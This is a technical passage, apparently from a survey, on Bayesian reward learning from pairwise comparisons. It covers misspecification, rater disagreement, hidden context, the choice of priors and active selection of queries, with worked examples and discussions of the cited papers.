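Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a narrower posterior. But the retraining uses only the posterior mean, so the width cannot have affected it directly. The later rounds used more pairs, which both improves the mean and narrows the posterior. The rewards may also have grown or shrunk between rounds, which acts like a change in the penalty's strength. To test whether the posterior is narrow enough, an auditor could draw several weight vectors from it and retrain a model with each. If some of those models hacked the reward and others didn't, the remaining ambiguity would still matter.

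Successful retraining also doesn't prove that the inferred reward is the one the developer used. Suppose the audit recovered the log-ratio perfectly. Training the original model on it with penalty strength τ has the optimum

π_B(o) × w(o)^(1/τ), divided by a constant.

With τ = 1, this is π_B(o) × π_E(o)/π_B(o) = π_E(o), which is the tuned model. The log-ratio therefore reproduces any tuned model, including one whose training went wrong. In the example with three continuations, retraining on the drifted model's log-ratio would again produce 70% bland text at τ = 1, and 92% at τ = 0.5. Rude text would fall to 5% or less in both cases, so the toxicity curve would look like a success even though the developer never rewarded blandness.

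## When the posterior is narrow and wrong

A posterior keeps narrowing as comparisons arrive, even when the model is misspecified, meaning that no reward function in it reproduces how people choose. The posterior can then become very narrow around a reward function that ranks the options wrongly. Non-identifiability is easier to notice because it leaves the posterior wide along the null directions.

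### The closest-fitting reward

Suppose people choose the first option in a pair with probability q, and a reward function predicts p. The KL divergence between the two is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is zero when p = q and grows as they move apart. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit with unlimited data minimises the average of this divergence over the pairs, weighted by how often people compare each one. Two datasets from the same people can therefore have different closest-fitting rewards, if they contain different pairs.

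Kleijn and van der Vaart show in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012) that the posterior contracts around the closest fit, provided there is only one. Their 2006 paper, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, covers models with infinitely many parameters, so a more flexible reward function does not help if no reward function can fit the choices. Wang and Blei prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that variational approximations centre on the same value, so they do not help either.

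The width can be wrong too. With n independent observations, the posterior approaches a normal distribution with covariance V⁻¹/n, where V is the curvature of the average divergence at the closest fit. If someone collected the data many times over, the best-fitting weights would vary with covariance

V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n,

where D is the average of the log-likelihood's gradient for one observation times its own transpose. Statisticians call this the *sandwich covariance*. When the model is correct, D equals V and the two covariances agree.

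Suppose 100 annotators each judge the same pair ten times and always repeat their first answer, and 80% of them prefer the first option. A Bradley-Terry model treats the 1,000 choices as independent and gives a standard deviation of 0.08 for the reward gap. But only 100 of them are independent, and the sandwich formula, applied to annotators instead of choices, gives 0.25. The model's 95% interval would contain the closest-fitting gap only about 46% of the time. Intervals can also be too wide. Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example in which an interval's true coverage ranges from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending on how variable the data are.

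The sandwich formula corrects the width around the closest-fitting reward, but this reward may still be far from what people value.

### Differences that people barely notice

Xing's attention model, in which the log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ, shows one way this happens. Here Δ is the gap a person would see between the options after careful thought, attention β is high when information is easy to get, and the default η could be a habit of favouring whichever answer comes first. The model draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of finding out which option is better. Xing uses the formula as a simplified description of behaviour, because the theory implies it exactly only under further conditions.

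With no default, a reward gap of 1 and attention of 1 give a 73% chance of choosing the better option, and so do a gap of 4 and attention of 0.25. The second case could arise when one answer has a serious error that most people miss. A model that fixes attention at 1 estimates a gap of 1 in both cases, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.07 after 1,000 comparisons.

A model that includes attention gives a wider posterior because it accounts for an ambiguity that the model without attention leaves out. Suppose the prior makes attention equally likely to be 1 or 0.25 and gives the gap a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. After the same 1,000 comparisons, the posterior for the gap has two peaks, one near 1 with 62% probability and one near 4 with 38%. Its standard deviation is about 1.5. A million comparisons would narrow each peak but leave these probabilities unchanged,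 because only the prior distinguishes the two explanations.

Low attention preserves the ranking if it is the same in every comparison. A Bradley-Terry model then fits perfectly, with all the rewards multiplied by β. Defaults, however, can reverse the ranking. Suppose a careful answer has a reward of 2 and a polished one has a reward of 1, attention is 0.5, and polish adds 1 by default to the log-odds of being chosen. The log-odds of choosing the careful answer are 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5, so people choose it 38% of the time. If polish has this effect in every comparison, a Bradley-Terry model still fits perfectly, but it includes the default in the reward and ranks the polished answer first.

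### When no reward fits

When attention varies between pairs, there may be no reward function that reproduces the choices. Xing gives an exact test for this. If a reward function r fits, then going from A to B to C and back to A gives log-odds that add up to

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

The log-odds around any other cycle must also add up to zero. Conversely, if the log-odds around every cycle add up to zero and the comparisons connect all the items, we can set one item's reward to zero and find any other item's reward by adding the log-odds along a path between them. Every path gives the same total, so the resulting reward function fits the log-odds.

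Preferences that run in a circle are the clearest example. If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time, the log-odds around the circle add up to 3, whereas under a logistic choice model any reward function would make them add up to 0. With equal numbers of comparisons, the closest-fitting rewards are all equal, so the posterior narrows around the conclusion that people are indifferent. Varying attention can't cause such a circle unless there are also defaults, because without them the majority in each pair favours the better option.

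Attention alone can still reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and people compare each pair equally often. The table shows one version of the example.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Actual choices | Closest Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
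| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Every majority is right, but the log-odds around the cycle add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 rather than 0, so no reward function fits exactly. The closest fit gives rewards of 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C. It puts B first because the best fit must match each item's total number of wins. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 120 times and B about 128 times, mostly because B's advantage over C is easy to see.

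With a wide prior and choices in exactly these proportions, the posterior probability that A is better than B is 24% after 100 comparisons of each pair, 1% after 1,000, and less than one in a billion after 10,000. The posterior's width is nearly correct. After 1,000 comparisons of each pair, the posterior standard deviation of the gap between A and B is 0.054 and the sandwich formula gives 0.052, so an analyst who corrected the width would be just as confident in the wrong ranking.

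The result also depends on which pairs people compare. If nobody compared B with C, rewards of 0.4 for A and 0 for the others would fit perfectly, and A would rank first.

### Why choices cannot separate reward, attention and defaults

It might seem that a better model could recover the true rewards from the same choices. Xing proves that this is impossible without further assumptions. Let ℓ be the log-odds for a pair. For any rewards and any attention values, we can choose the default

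η = ℓ − βΔ

for each pair, and the model then reproduces every choice probability. If we rule out defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority in every pair still fit, with attention β = ℓ/Δ. All three rows below fit the choices in the example.

| Rewards of A, B and C | Attention for AB, AC and BC | Defaults for AB, AC and BC |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 0.04, 0.04, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
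| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.4, 2.4, 3 |

The bottom row reverses the true ranking. A model with a free default for every pair would represent this ambiguity accurately, but its posterior for the rewards would depend mostly on its priors, so it would not be very useful. A useful model needs restrictions, such as assuming that each annotator pays the same attention to every choice, and the accuracy of its conclusions depends on the accuracy of those restrictions.

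### Evidence from votes and response times

Xing tested the cycle condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models without knowing which models wrote them. The dataset had 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing removed ties, dropped pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes, and kept the largest connected group of models, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

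Even if a reward function fits, random variation in the votes can keep the log-odds around a cycle from summing to zero. Xing therefore measured the share of the variation in the log-odds that no rewards could account for, and calculated the same share for 2,000 datasets simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry model. The observed share was 4.2%. The simulations averaged 2.5%, and only about 0.8% of them reached the observed share.

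The misfit in this analysis is real but small. After a rough correction for noise, it amounts to 0.0013 bits per comparison, as we would expect if the fitted win rates were typically wrong by about two percentage points. The evidence for it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, with the p-value rising from 0.008 to 0.06. The misfit also doesn't establish that attention is the cause, because the votes combine many prompts and voters, and Xing acknowledges that combining them can produce the same pattern.

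Xing's second dataset, collected by Tavares and colleagues, measures attention more directly. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap is known. The factor multiplying the gap ranged across participants from 0.45 to 2.70, which corresponds to 61% and 94% correct choices at a gap of 1. The factor includes eyesight and effort as well as attention, but a Bradley-Terry model that pooled these people would wrongly assume it was the same for everyone.

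A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. When people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher. This resembles a default, although people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it. Judging angles is much simpler than judging essays or code, so these results show that attention can vary widely but don't measure how much it varies among annotators of language models.

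### What Bradley-Terry learning recovers

Pukdee and colleagues start from the data instead of a theory of how people choose. Each record contains a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. They prove that some reward function fits whenever the winner and loser are independent given the prompt, for example when one source generates all the winners and another generates all the losers. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability among the winners and its probability among the losers. This generalises the log-ratio in the audit, where the tuned model supplied all the winners.

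They also ran a simulation in which they altered a set of true choice probabilities so that no reward function could reproduce them, while keeping the closest-fitting reward function the same. They then trained a small neural network on both versions.

| Choices | Number of comparisons | Error in the reward | Error in the choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward fits | 128 | 0.24 | 6.9 points |
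| A reward fits | 131,072 | 0.10 | 2.8 points |
| No reward fits | 128 | 0.25 | 10.2 points |
| No reward fits | 131,072 | 0.07 | 6.6 points |

The table reports the error in the learned reward relative to the closest-fitting reward. When no reward fits the choices, the network still learns the closest one accurately, but its choice probabilities remain wrong by more than six percentage points on average. An analyst who checked only the stability of the estimated reward would miss this error.

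Pukdee and colleagues trained linear rewards on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on general-purpose pairs from UltraFeedback. The reward trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the pairs correctly, while two trained on safety-related comparisons ranked 74% and 75% correctly. The researchers attribute the difference partly to how little the safety comparisons vary in the ways that matter for the test pairs. Annotators may also have applied different standards, and the test labels came from another reward model, not from people. Whatever the cause, a reward that fits one set of pairs best can do noticeably worse on another.

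### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general condition for when a wrong model of behaviour still recovers a reward equivalent to the true one. They first choose which rewards count as equivalent, for example those that rank all options in the same way. They assume unlimited data, and a model that would recover an equivalent reward if it were correct. They prove that the wrong model still does so exactly when people behave as it would predict for some reward equivalent to the true one.

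If everyone pays half as much attention as the model assumes, their choices match what the model predicts for rewards half as large as the true ones. Halving the rewards keeps the ranking, so this error is harmless. If people favour polish by default, their choices match what the model predicts for a reward with a bonus for polish, which can change the ranking. If attention varies between pairs, there may be no reward for which the model predicts the choices, and the theory then counts the model as unsafe. The fitted ranking may still be right, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

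This condition treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it cannot distinguish a small error from a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between rewards instead. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers would be misleading. Multiplying a reward by a hundred moves it far away without changing which behaviour is best, and a tiny reward is close to its negative even though the two lead to opposite behaviour. Their measure is zero only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their analysis covers demonstrations by agents assumed to be optimal or nearly optimal, so it does not give an error bound for pairwise comparisons.

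Learning the model of behaviour along with the reward does not easily solve the problem. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a learner looking for the simplest combination of the two will always find some degenerate solutions. Like Xing's proof, this means that the analyst needs assumptions from outside the data. Better assumptions do help, since the paper also reports that Chan and colleagues found large errors in experiments with wrong models of behaviour, and smaller errors when the models were more accurate.

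### Checking the choice model

Analysts can test the cycle condition when people compare the same pairs many times. If the comparisons connect all the items, the number of independent cycles is the number of pairs minus the number of items, plus one. The Chatbot Arena data have 43 independent cycles. In most language-model data, each response appears in only one pair, so there are no cycles to test.

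A failed cycle test also doesn't prove that no reward function exists. Suppose people follow Thurstone's normal version of the model, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's, which is 1 higher than C's. They choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% and A over C 98%. The log-odds around the cycle add up to −0.42 instead of 0, although a single reward function produced all the choices. Strictly, the Chatbot Arena result rejects only scalar scores combined with the logistic curve, though Xing describes it as rejecting every scalar score.

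Refitting with another link function, the curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities, can reveal this kind of error. If the normal curve fits much better than the logistic curve, or the two give different rankings, the conclusions depended on the curve. Fang and colleagues mention a recent model that leaves the curve unspecified. Agreement between two curves, however, is weak evidence that the ranking is right. In the example with attention, the normal model gives A a reward of 0.60 and B a reward of 0.69, so it wrongly ranks B above A, as Bradley-Terry does.

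No other curve would make the model fit. Fang and colleagues explain that all the usual models of this type imply strong stochastic transitivity. Since people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, these models require them to choose A over C at least 88% of the time, but they choose A over C only 60% of the time. Researchers can test this condition directly to avoid blaming the reward function for an error in the curve, but the test can miss smaller violations of the Bradley-Terry model.

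Checking calibration on held-out comparisons works even if nobody repeats a pair, but errors can cancel within a group of similar predictions. In the attention example, the fit predicts 73% for A over C and 75% for B over C, while the actual figures are 60% and 88%. The predicted and actual figures both average 74%, so this group looks perfectly calibrated.

The error for A over B would be visible if that comparison had its own group, because the fit predicts that people choose A 47% of the time and they actually choose it 60% of the time. But if a test includes every pair in both orders, as the RewardUQ tests did, this error would cancel too if both copies fell into one group. The model would then pass the whole test while ranking the items wrongly. Also grouping the comparisons by features such as the difference in length makes errors less likely to cancel.

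None of these checks would detect that people choose the more polished option by default. The fitted reward predicts people's choices perfectly, so the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, the logistic curve is correct, and the held-out predictions are accurate for each pair.

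## What the spread of rewards stands for

There are four ways to interpret the spread of a posterior over reward functions, and they call for different responses.

| Interpretation | Example | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of one true reward | People may value sources or length, but the comparisons always varied both together | Ask about pairs that separate the two |
| Different descriptions of the same preferences | Two rewards differ by a constant added to every option | Use either one |
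| Disagreement between people | Half the raters like long answers and half dislike them | Treat people differently, or choose a rule for settling the conflict |
| No settled preference | A rater cannot say whether a moving poem is better than a funny one | Do not read a preference into a forced choice |

A difference between reward functions reflects ignorance, rather than mere redescription, when some possible choice would settle it. For example, a choice between a short answer with sources and a longer one without them would show whether people value length or sources more, but no choice would reveal a constant added to every reward.

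Reward functions in the standard posterior can differ for only two reasons: the data leave the preferences uncertain, or different reward functions describe the same preferences. Each weight vector is a hypothesis about a single reward function behind all the choices. If half the posterior draws favour sources and half favour length, it does not follow that people are split in the same way.

### Raters with opposite preferences

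Suppose every comparison has a feature difference of 1, α is 1, and half the raters have a weight of 2 while the other half have a weight of −2. The first group chooses the first option 88% of the time and the second group 12%, so the pooled share is 50%. With a prior variance of 1, 1,000 comparisons give a posterior mean of about 0 and a precision of 1,000 × 0.25 + 1 = 251, so the standard deviation is 0.06. A developer would confidently conclude that people don't care about the feature, although every rater has a strong opinion about it.

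Varying the size of the feature difference would not reveal the two groups. At a difference of x, the pooled share is the average of σ(2x) and σ(−2x), which is always one half. Fang and colleagues describe mixture models, which average the Bradley-Terry probabilities of several groups. Such a model could represent the two groups, but these data would not distinguish them from a single indifferent group. The posterior under the single-reward model is narrow only because that model assumes everyone has the same reward.

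*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that this problem is general. One comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, but two per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences under mild conditions. In the example, a rater with a weight of 2 or −2 favours the same side in both comparisons 79% of the time, and an indifferent rater does so 50% of the time. The difference would almost certainly be detectable with a hundred raters making two comparisons each. The two comparisons can involve different options, so that raters don't simply repeat a remembered answer.

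### Repeated questions and abstentions

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) ask what choices on a single pair reveal if raters may have no preference and toss a coin when forced to choose. Each population below chooses the first option 80% of the time.

| Population | Two raters disagree | A rater contradicts their own earlier answer | Raters abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
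| Everyone chooses the first option 80% of the time | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| 80% of raters always choose it and 20% never do | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% always choose it and 40% have no preference | 32% | 20% | 40% |

If each choice comes from a different, anonymous rater, the data are identical in all three cases. Asking the same rater twice measures stable disagreement, and letting raters abstain measures how often they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that determining both quantities requires both methods.

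The proof assumes that repeated answers are independent given the rater's preferences. Raters who remember their first answer and repeat it would appear to have a firm preference. So would raters with no preference who always pick the option on the left, unless the researcher swaps the order.

The method also needs many answers about each pair. In the paper's simulations, 512 ordinary choices per pair, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 choices with an option to abstain, were enough to distinguish noise, disagreement and missing preferences. Most language-model datasets have one label per pair, so a developer would have to combine similar pairs.

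Few public datasets can be used to measure disagreement between annotators. *Whose Gold?* (2026) measures it on MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The well-known PRISM and HelpSteer2 datasets were unsuitable for the study because no two PRISM annotators rate the same item, and HelpSteer2 provides only aggregated scores without annotator identities.

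### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is, which instructions they followed and what they knew. In the paper's main example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have no use for information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

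Suppose that including the information is worth 5 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to the other 80%, so its average value is 0.2. If users choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, they pick the answer that includes it 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 27% = 41% of the time. The fitted reward gap is therefore −0.35, and the assistant learns to leave the information out. Users would make the same choices if including it were worth −0.35 to everyone, so no method could recover the average from these data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for raters who never make errors. Taking an average also assumes that a point of reward means the same for every user, and choices cannot establish that.

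Their proposed method learns a distribution of rewards for each option. In one version, option A has mean μ_A and standard deviation s_A, and the chance that it beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)).

This spread is meant to capture hidden context, so unlike finite-sample uncertainty it need not shrink as data accumulate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The text itself accounted for 89% of the variation in reward for a model trained on the helpfulness choices, 77% for one trained on the harmlessness choices, and 53% for one trained on both. The method therefore detected the conflict without access to the raters' instructions. The researchers then used a second version of the method to score each response by the bottom 1% of its reward distribution. With this scoring, the model scored a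 harmful response above a safe one 13% of the time on prompts designed to elicit harm, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model.

The learned spread is still hard to interpret. The formula treats the rewards of A and B as independent, although the same person judges both. If the two means are equal, it gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen whatever the standard deviations are, so the model can't estimate the spread from an evenly split pair, only from how each option does against others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random error as hidden context. A wide distribution could therefore reflect disagreement, mixed instructions or noise, and single anonymous choices are not enough to distinguish them.

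### Fitting a reward as a way of voting

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what happens when one reward function is fitted to the choices of raters who disagree. If each option's reward can be set independently and people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted function ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 30% prefer B to C and C to A. A wins 70% of its comparisons, B wins 65% and C wins 15%, so A comes first. Now add a paraphrase of C, which everyone ranks next to C. A still wins 70%, but B now wins 77% and takes first place, although nobody has changed their mind and 70% still prefer A to everything else. Halpern and colleagues point out that this matters for language models because they readily produce many versions of the same answer. The 70% could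 put A back in first place by pretending to prefer both versions of C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025), Xiao, Shi and colleagues suggest replacing the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. A then comes first with or without the paraphrase, because it wins every majority vote. They argue that the usual practice of collecting one label per pair has the same effect. But a single label is one rater's opinion, and here it would favour B over A 30% of the time. Majority labels also discard the size of each majority, which is needed to estimate reward gaps.

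A fitted linear reward can contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose 70% of raters have weights (3, −1), 30% have (−1, 3), and nobody makes errors. Half the comparisons have a feature difference of (2, 0) and half have (0, 1). The first option wins 70% of the (2, 0) comparisons and 30% of the (0, 1) comparisons, so the fitted weights are 0.42 and −0.85. For a pair that differs by (1, 1), every rater prefers the first option, but the fitted reward gap is −0.42. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that this can happen even when the data include every rater's choice on every pair.

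### Should the prior fill the gap?

Even when everyone shares one reward, the comparisons can leave part of it undetermined. In the example with sources and length, 1,000 comparisons determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. The dispute is over whether to report a posterior for the difference or just the set of values that fit the comparisons.

Bayesians argue that if a developer must choose between a short answer with sources and one without sources that is 100 words longer, the developer needs more than these comparisons to decide. A prior that states what the developer already believed is a reasonable basis for the choice, so it can legitimately influence the result.

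The opposing view is that a report should give only what the evidence supports. Manski, in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, follows the economist Koopmans in defining identification by what we could conclude if we knew the exact probability distribution of the observations. In the example, even exact choice probabilities would give only a line of possible weights, so on this view the report should give the whole line. In reward learning, Skalse and colleagues follow Manski by describing every reward that fits under stated assumptions, instead of adding assumptions until only one remains. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) lets researchers omit the prior on the undetermined part when that prior is hard to specify or conflicts with this view.

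Both sides accept that more data of the same kind will not remove the prior's influence. Their disagreement depends on whether acting requires a single prior and whether the prior expresses anyone's beliefs. Acting does not strictly require a single prior, because a developer could, for example, choose the option with the best worst case. It is doubtful that the standard Gaussian prior expresses anyone's beliefs.

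The prior N(0, I) has a mean of zero, so it favours small weights. Weights of (0.69, 0.69) and (3, −1.62) fit the choices equally well, but the prior makes the second pair about 200 times less plausible than the first. A modeller might believe that large opposing weights are rare, but if they chose the Gaussian for convenience, the factor of 200 has no justification.

The result also depends on how the modeller describes the options. Suppose the citations take up 80 of the 100 extra words. One analyst measures total length, so the feature difference is (1, 1). Another counts only the words outside the citations, so the difference is (1, 0.2). Both analysts can express the same reward functions, and both use the prior N(0, I). They also have the same data, which give neither of them any evidence about the choice between the short answer with sources and the longer one without them. For that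 choice, the first analyst's posterior mean reward gap is 0, which corresponds to a 50% chance of choosing the sources. The second analyst's is 0.85, which corresponds to 70%.

A flat prior on the weights does not avoid the problem, because it is not flat on the choice probabilities. If the difference between the weights is uniform between −10 and 10, the prior probability that people choose one of the two answers more than 95% of the time is 71%. With a uniform prior on the choice probability, that figure is 10%.

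A Bayesian can reply that a real belief about rewards stays the same when the features are expressed in different coordinates, because the distribution changes along with them. This is correct, but it applies only to priors that someone has thought about. Gustafson, who found that the posterior's shape can be useful, assumes a "scientifically intuitive" parametrisation for which investigators would feel comfortable specifying a prior. They might feel comfortable doing so for sources and length, but not for the thousands of internal features of a language model.

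The set of consistent rewards is the same for both analysts, but here it allows any difference between the weights, so it gives the developer no guidance. If the developer assumes that neither weight is negative, the chance of choosing the sources must lie between 20% and 80%. This assumption also comes from outside the data, but a reader can easily see it and reject it.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes an intermediate approach by Giacomini and Kitagawa that uses one prior for what the data determine and every possible distribution for the rest. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* describes another, which considers only priors close to a chosen benchmark. In the example, letting the prior variance of each weight range from 1 to 4 gives posterior mean differences from −0.83 to 0.83, or chances from 30% to 70%. When the prior is a default Gaussian on learned features, reporting such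 a range is better than reporting a single posterior because it shows how much the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of prior.

### When there is no settled preference

A rater can lack a preference between two options without considering them equally good. Slightly improving one option helps to distinguish a tie from an inability to compare. If the rater thinks poem A and joke B are equally good, they should prefer an improved poem, A+, to B. If they cannot compare poems with jokes, they may still have no preference between A+ and B, in which case their preferences are *incomplete*.

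Suppose such a rater chooses A+ over A 95% of the time and picks at random whenever B is one of the options. The log-odds around the cycle add up to 2.9 instead of 0, so no Bradley-Terry reward fits. With equal numbers of comparisons, the closest fit gives A+ a reward of 0.66, B a reward of 0 and A a reward of −0.66. After 1,000 comparisons of each pair, the posterior standard deviation of the reward gap between A+ and B is only 0.06. The posterior would therefore make it nearly certain that A+ is better than B, although the rater has no preference between them.

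Other causes can produce the same pattern. Half the raters might strongly prefer either poem to the joke while the other half strongly prefer the joke, or the difference between poem and joke might be hard to notice. Repeated questions would reveal the split between raters. An option to abstain would help detect incomplete preferences, but Saravanan and colleagues caution that people may also abstain because two options are tied or they refuse to judge.

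Models that allow ties do not solve this. In the models that Fang and colleagues survey, the chance of a tie depends only on the reward gap. If poems A and A+ each often tie with B, their rewards would normally both be close to B's, so they would also often tie with each other, but our rater almost always prefers A+ to A.

Forced choices can also hide how many answers people find acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79.4% of the prompts, at least two annotators accepted more than one response. People may still prefer one acceptable answer to another, but a record of which one they chose does not show whether the other was also acceptable.

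### Goals and summaries

An inferred reward might describe a goal that the chooser has, or it might only summarise their choices. Which it does depends partly on what the analyst is trying to do. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts economists, who try to recover people's preferences from data, with engineers, who typically take the objective as given and look for the best way to achieve it. Sports statisticians use the Bradley-Terry formula for a third purpose. A chess rating, for example, summarises a player's results without describing what the player wants.

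A good fit does not show that the chooser has a goal. The pooled reward of zero fits the evenly split raters' choices perfectly but describes none of the raters. In the audit of language models, the log-ratio used as a reward would fit just as well even if someone had created the second model by randomly altering the first one's weights.

Changing the circumstances gives better evidence of why people prefer certain answers. Suppose people choose answers with sources 80% of the time. A positive weight on sources fits these choices whether people want reliable information or are choosing out of habit. If they learn that the sources are invented, those who want reliable information should stop preferring these answers, while those choosing out of habit will continue to prefer them.

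If people have a goal, the posterior's spread between sources and length reflects ignorance of something already true of them. If the reward is only a summary, the spread reflects uncertainty about how they would choose between pairs they haven't seen yet. They may have no settled way of choosing between those pairs, in which case there is no correct weight for further comparisons to reveal.

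## Choosing further comparisons and acting under the remaining uncertainty

When the spread of plausible reward functions comes from a lack of information, a developer can narrow it by asking about different pairs or collecting another kind of data. The remaining spread affects decisions because reward functions that fit the same comparisons may rank new responses differently.

### The most informative next pair

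Under the information-gain rule, a developer asks about the pair with the largest epistemic uncertainty, H(average p) − average H(p), because we should learn the most about the reward weights from the answer. The developer can estimate this quantity for every candidate pair by averaging over draws from the posterior.

In the example with sources and length, the variance of the weight difference stays at 2 however many pairs with Δφ = (1, 1) people compare. One comparison of a pair with Δφ = (1, −1), whichever option wins, cuts that variance to about 1.4 under the Laplace approximation, or 1.47 by numerical integration.

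A simpler rule is to ask about the pair whose predicted chance is closest to 50%. The (1, −1) pair and a pair with identical features both have a predicted chance of exactly 50%, so this rule can't distinguish them, even though the first is worth 0.22 bits and the second is worth nothing. It would also rank the identical pair above a pair that differs only in its sources, which is worth 0.07 bits. *BALD-SAM* (2026), a paper on image segmentation, makes the same criticism of methods that use only the uncertainty of the prediction.

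Information gain also rises with the size of the feature difference. A pair that differs by (2, −2) gives 0.46 bits, and more extreme pairs approach the limit of 1 bit because the weights then almost determine the choice. These pairs are easy to choose between, but using them assumes that the Bradley-Terry curve is accurate for large reward gaps, and the responses in them may be unlike anything the language model will produce.

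The developer can only choose from the pairs available. In the simulations of *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), the learner scored a random pool of pairs using 50 posterior draws. Each option's five features were independent random numbers, so the pool was likely to include pairs that separated any two features. In a language model's responses, the features may be correlated. If the model always writes more when it cites sources, no selection rule will find a (1, −1) pair, and the developer has to prompt for one or write it.

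### Several questions at once

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the rule is optimal only for one question in one round. In a batch, the answers can give overlapping information. Two copies of the (1, −1) pair score 0.22 bits each but give only 0.39 bits together. A batch of the highest-scoring pairs could therefore test one direction many times and the others too little. Even when the developer asks one question at a time, the best first question may not belong to the best sequence of ten.

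*Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to plan ahead, exploring possible sequences of questions and answers and concentrating on the promising ones. The posterior must be recomputed for each imagined answer, so the paper uses a variational approximation that takes less than a second. In its tests on real and synthetic data, planning reduced uncertainty more than the standard rules did within a limited number of questions. But planning does not correct an approximation that is too narrow along a null direction.

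### Recent tests of active selection

A posterior can also be concentrated on the wrong reward before the first question. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study robots that first learn a linear reward from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug upright but forget to keep it away from people. The robot then learns a misleading weight for distance to people, and the first few questions go towards correcting it.

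To fix this, they modify the posterior before asking any questions. They keep the estimates for features that the demonstrator handled well, make the prior flat for neglected features, and hold the weights of irrelevant features near zero. The information-gain rule then picks trajectories that differ in the neglected features. Averaged over 20 simulated settings, this method recovered 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten.

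Merker and colleagues also told people which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 participants, the edited prior and the explanations each improved the inferred reward after ten questions, and together they helped more than expected from their separate effects. The experimenters supplied the correct list of neglected features, which a robot would have to infer. In simulation, when only one feature was neglected, the benefit of the explanations peaked early and then declined. If someone judges only the distance to people, their answers don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright.

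Jayasinghe and colleagues test rules for choosing which pair to compare next when ranking items with a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model. Their new rules use the *knowledge gradient*, the expected improvement in the final result from one more comparison. They measure improvement by changes in the ranking, in the uncertainty about ranks or in how well the posterior separates the items. In simulations with low or moderate noise, a rule based on pairwise entropy recovered the ranking best. At the highest noise levels, the knowledge gradient for separation did better, possibly because heavy noise pushes most predicted probabilities towards 50%, so most pairs have similar entropy.

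Including occasional random pairs satisfies the conditions of a proof that the posterior converges under adaptive selection. A proposed reliability score compares the spread of the items' estimated rewards with the posterior uncertainty. In simulations, the score rose with accuracy, so it could help a developer decide when to stop. But it depends on the posterior's width, so a misspecified model could score well while ranking the items wrongly.

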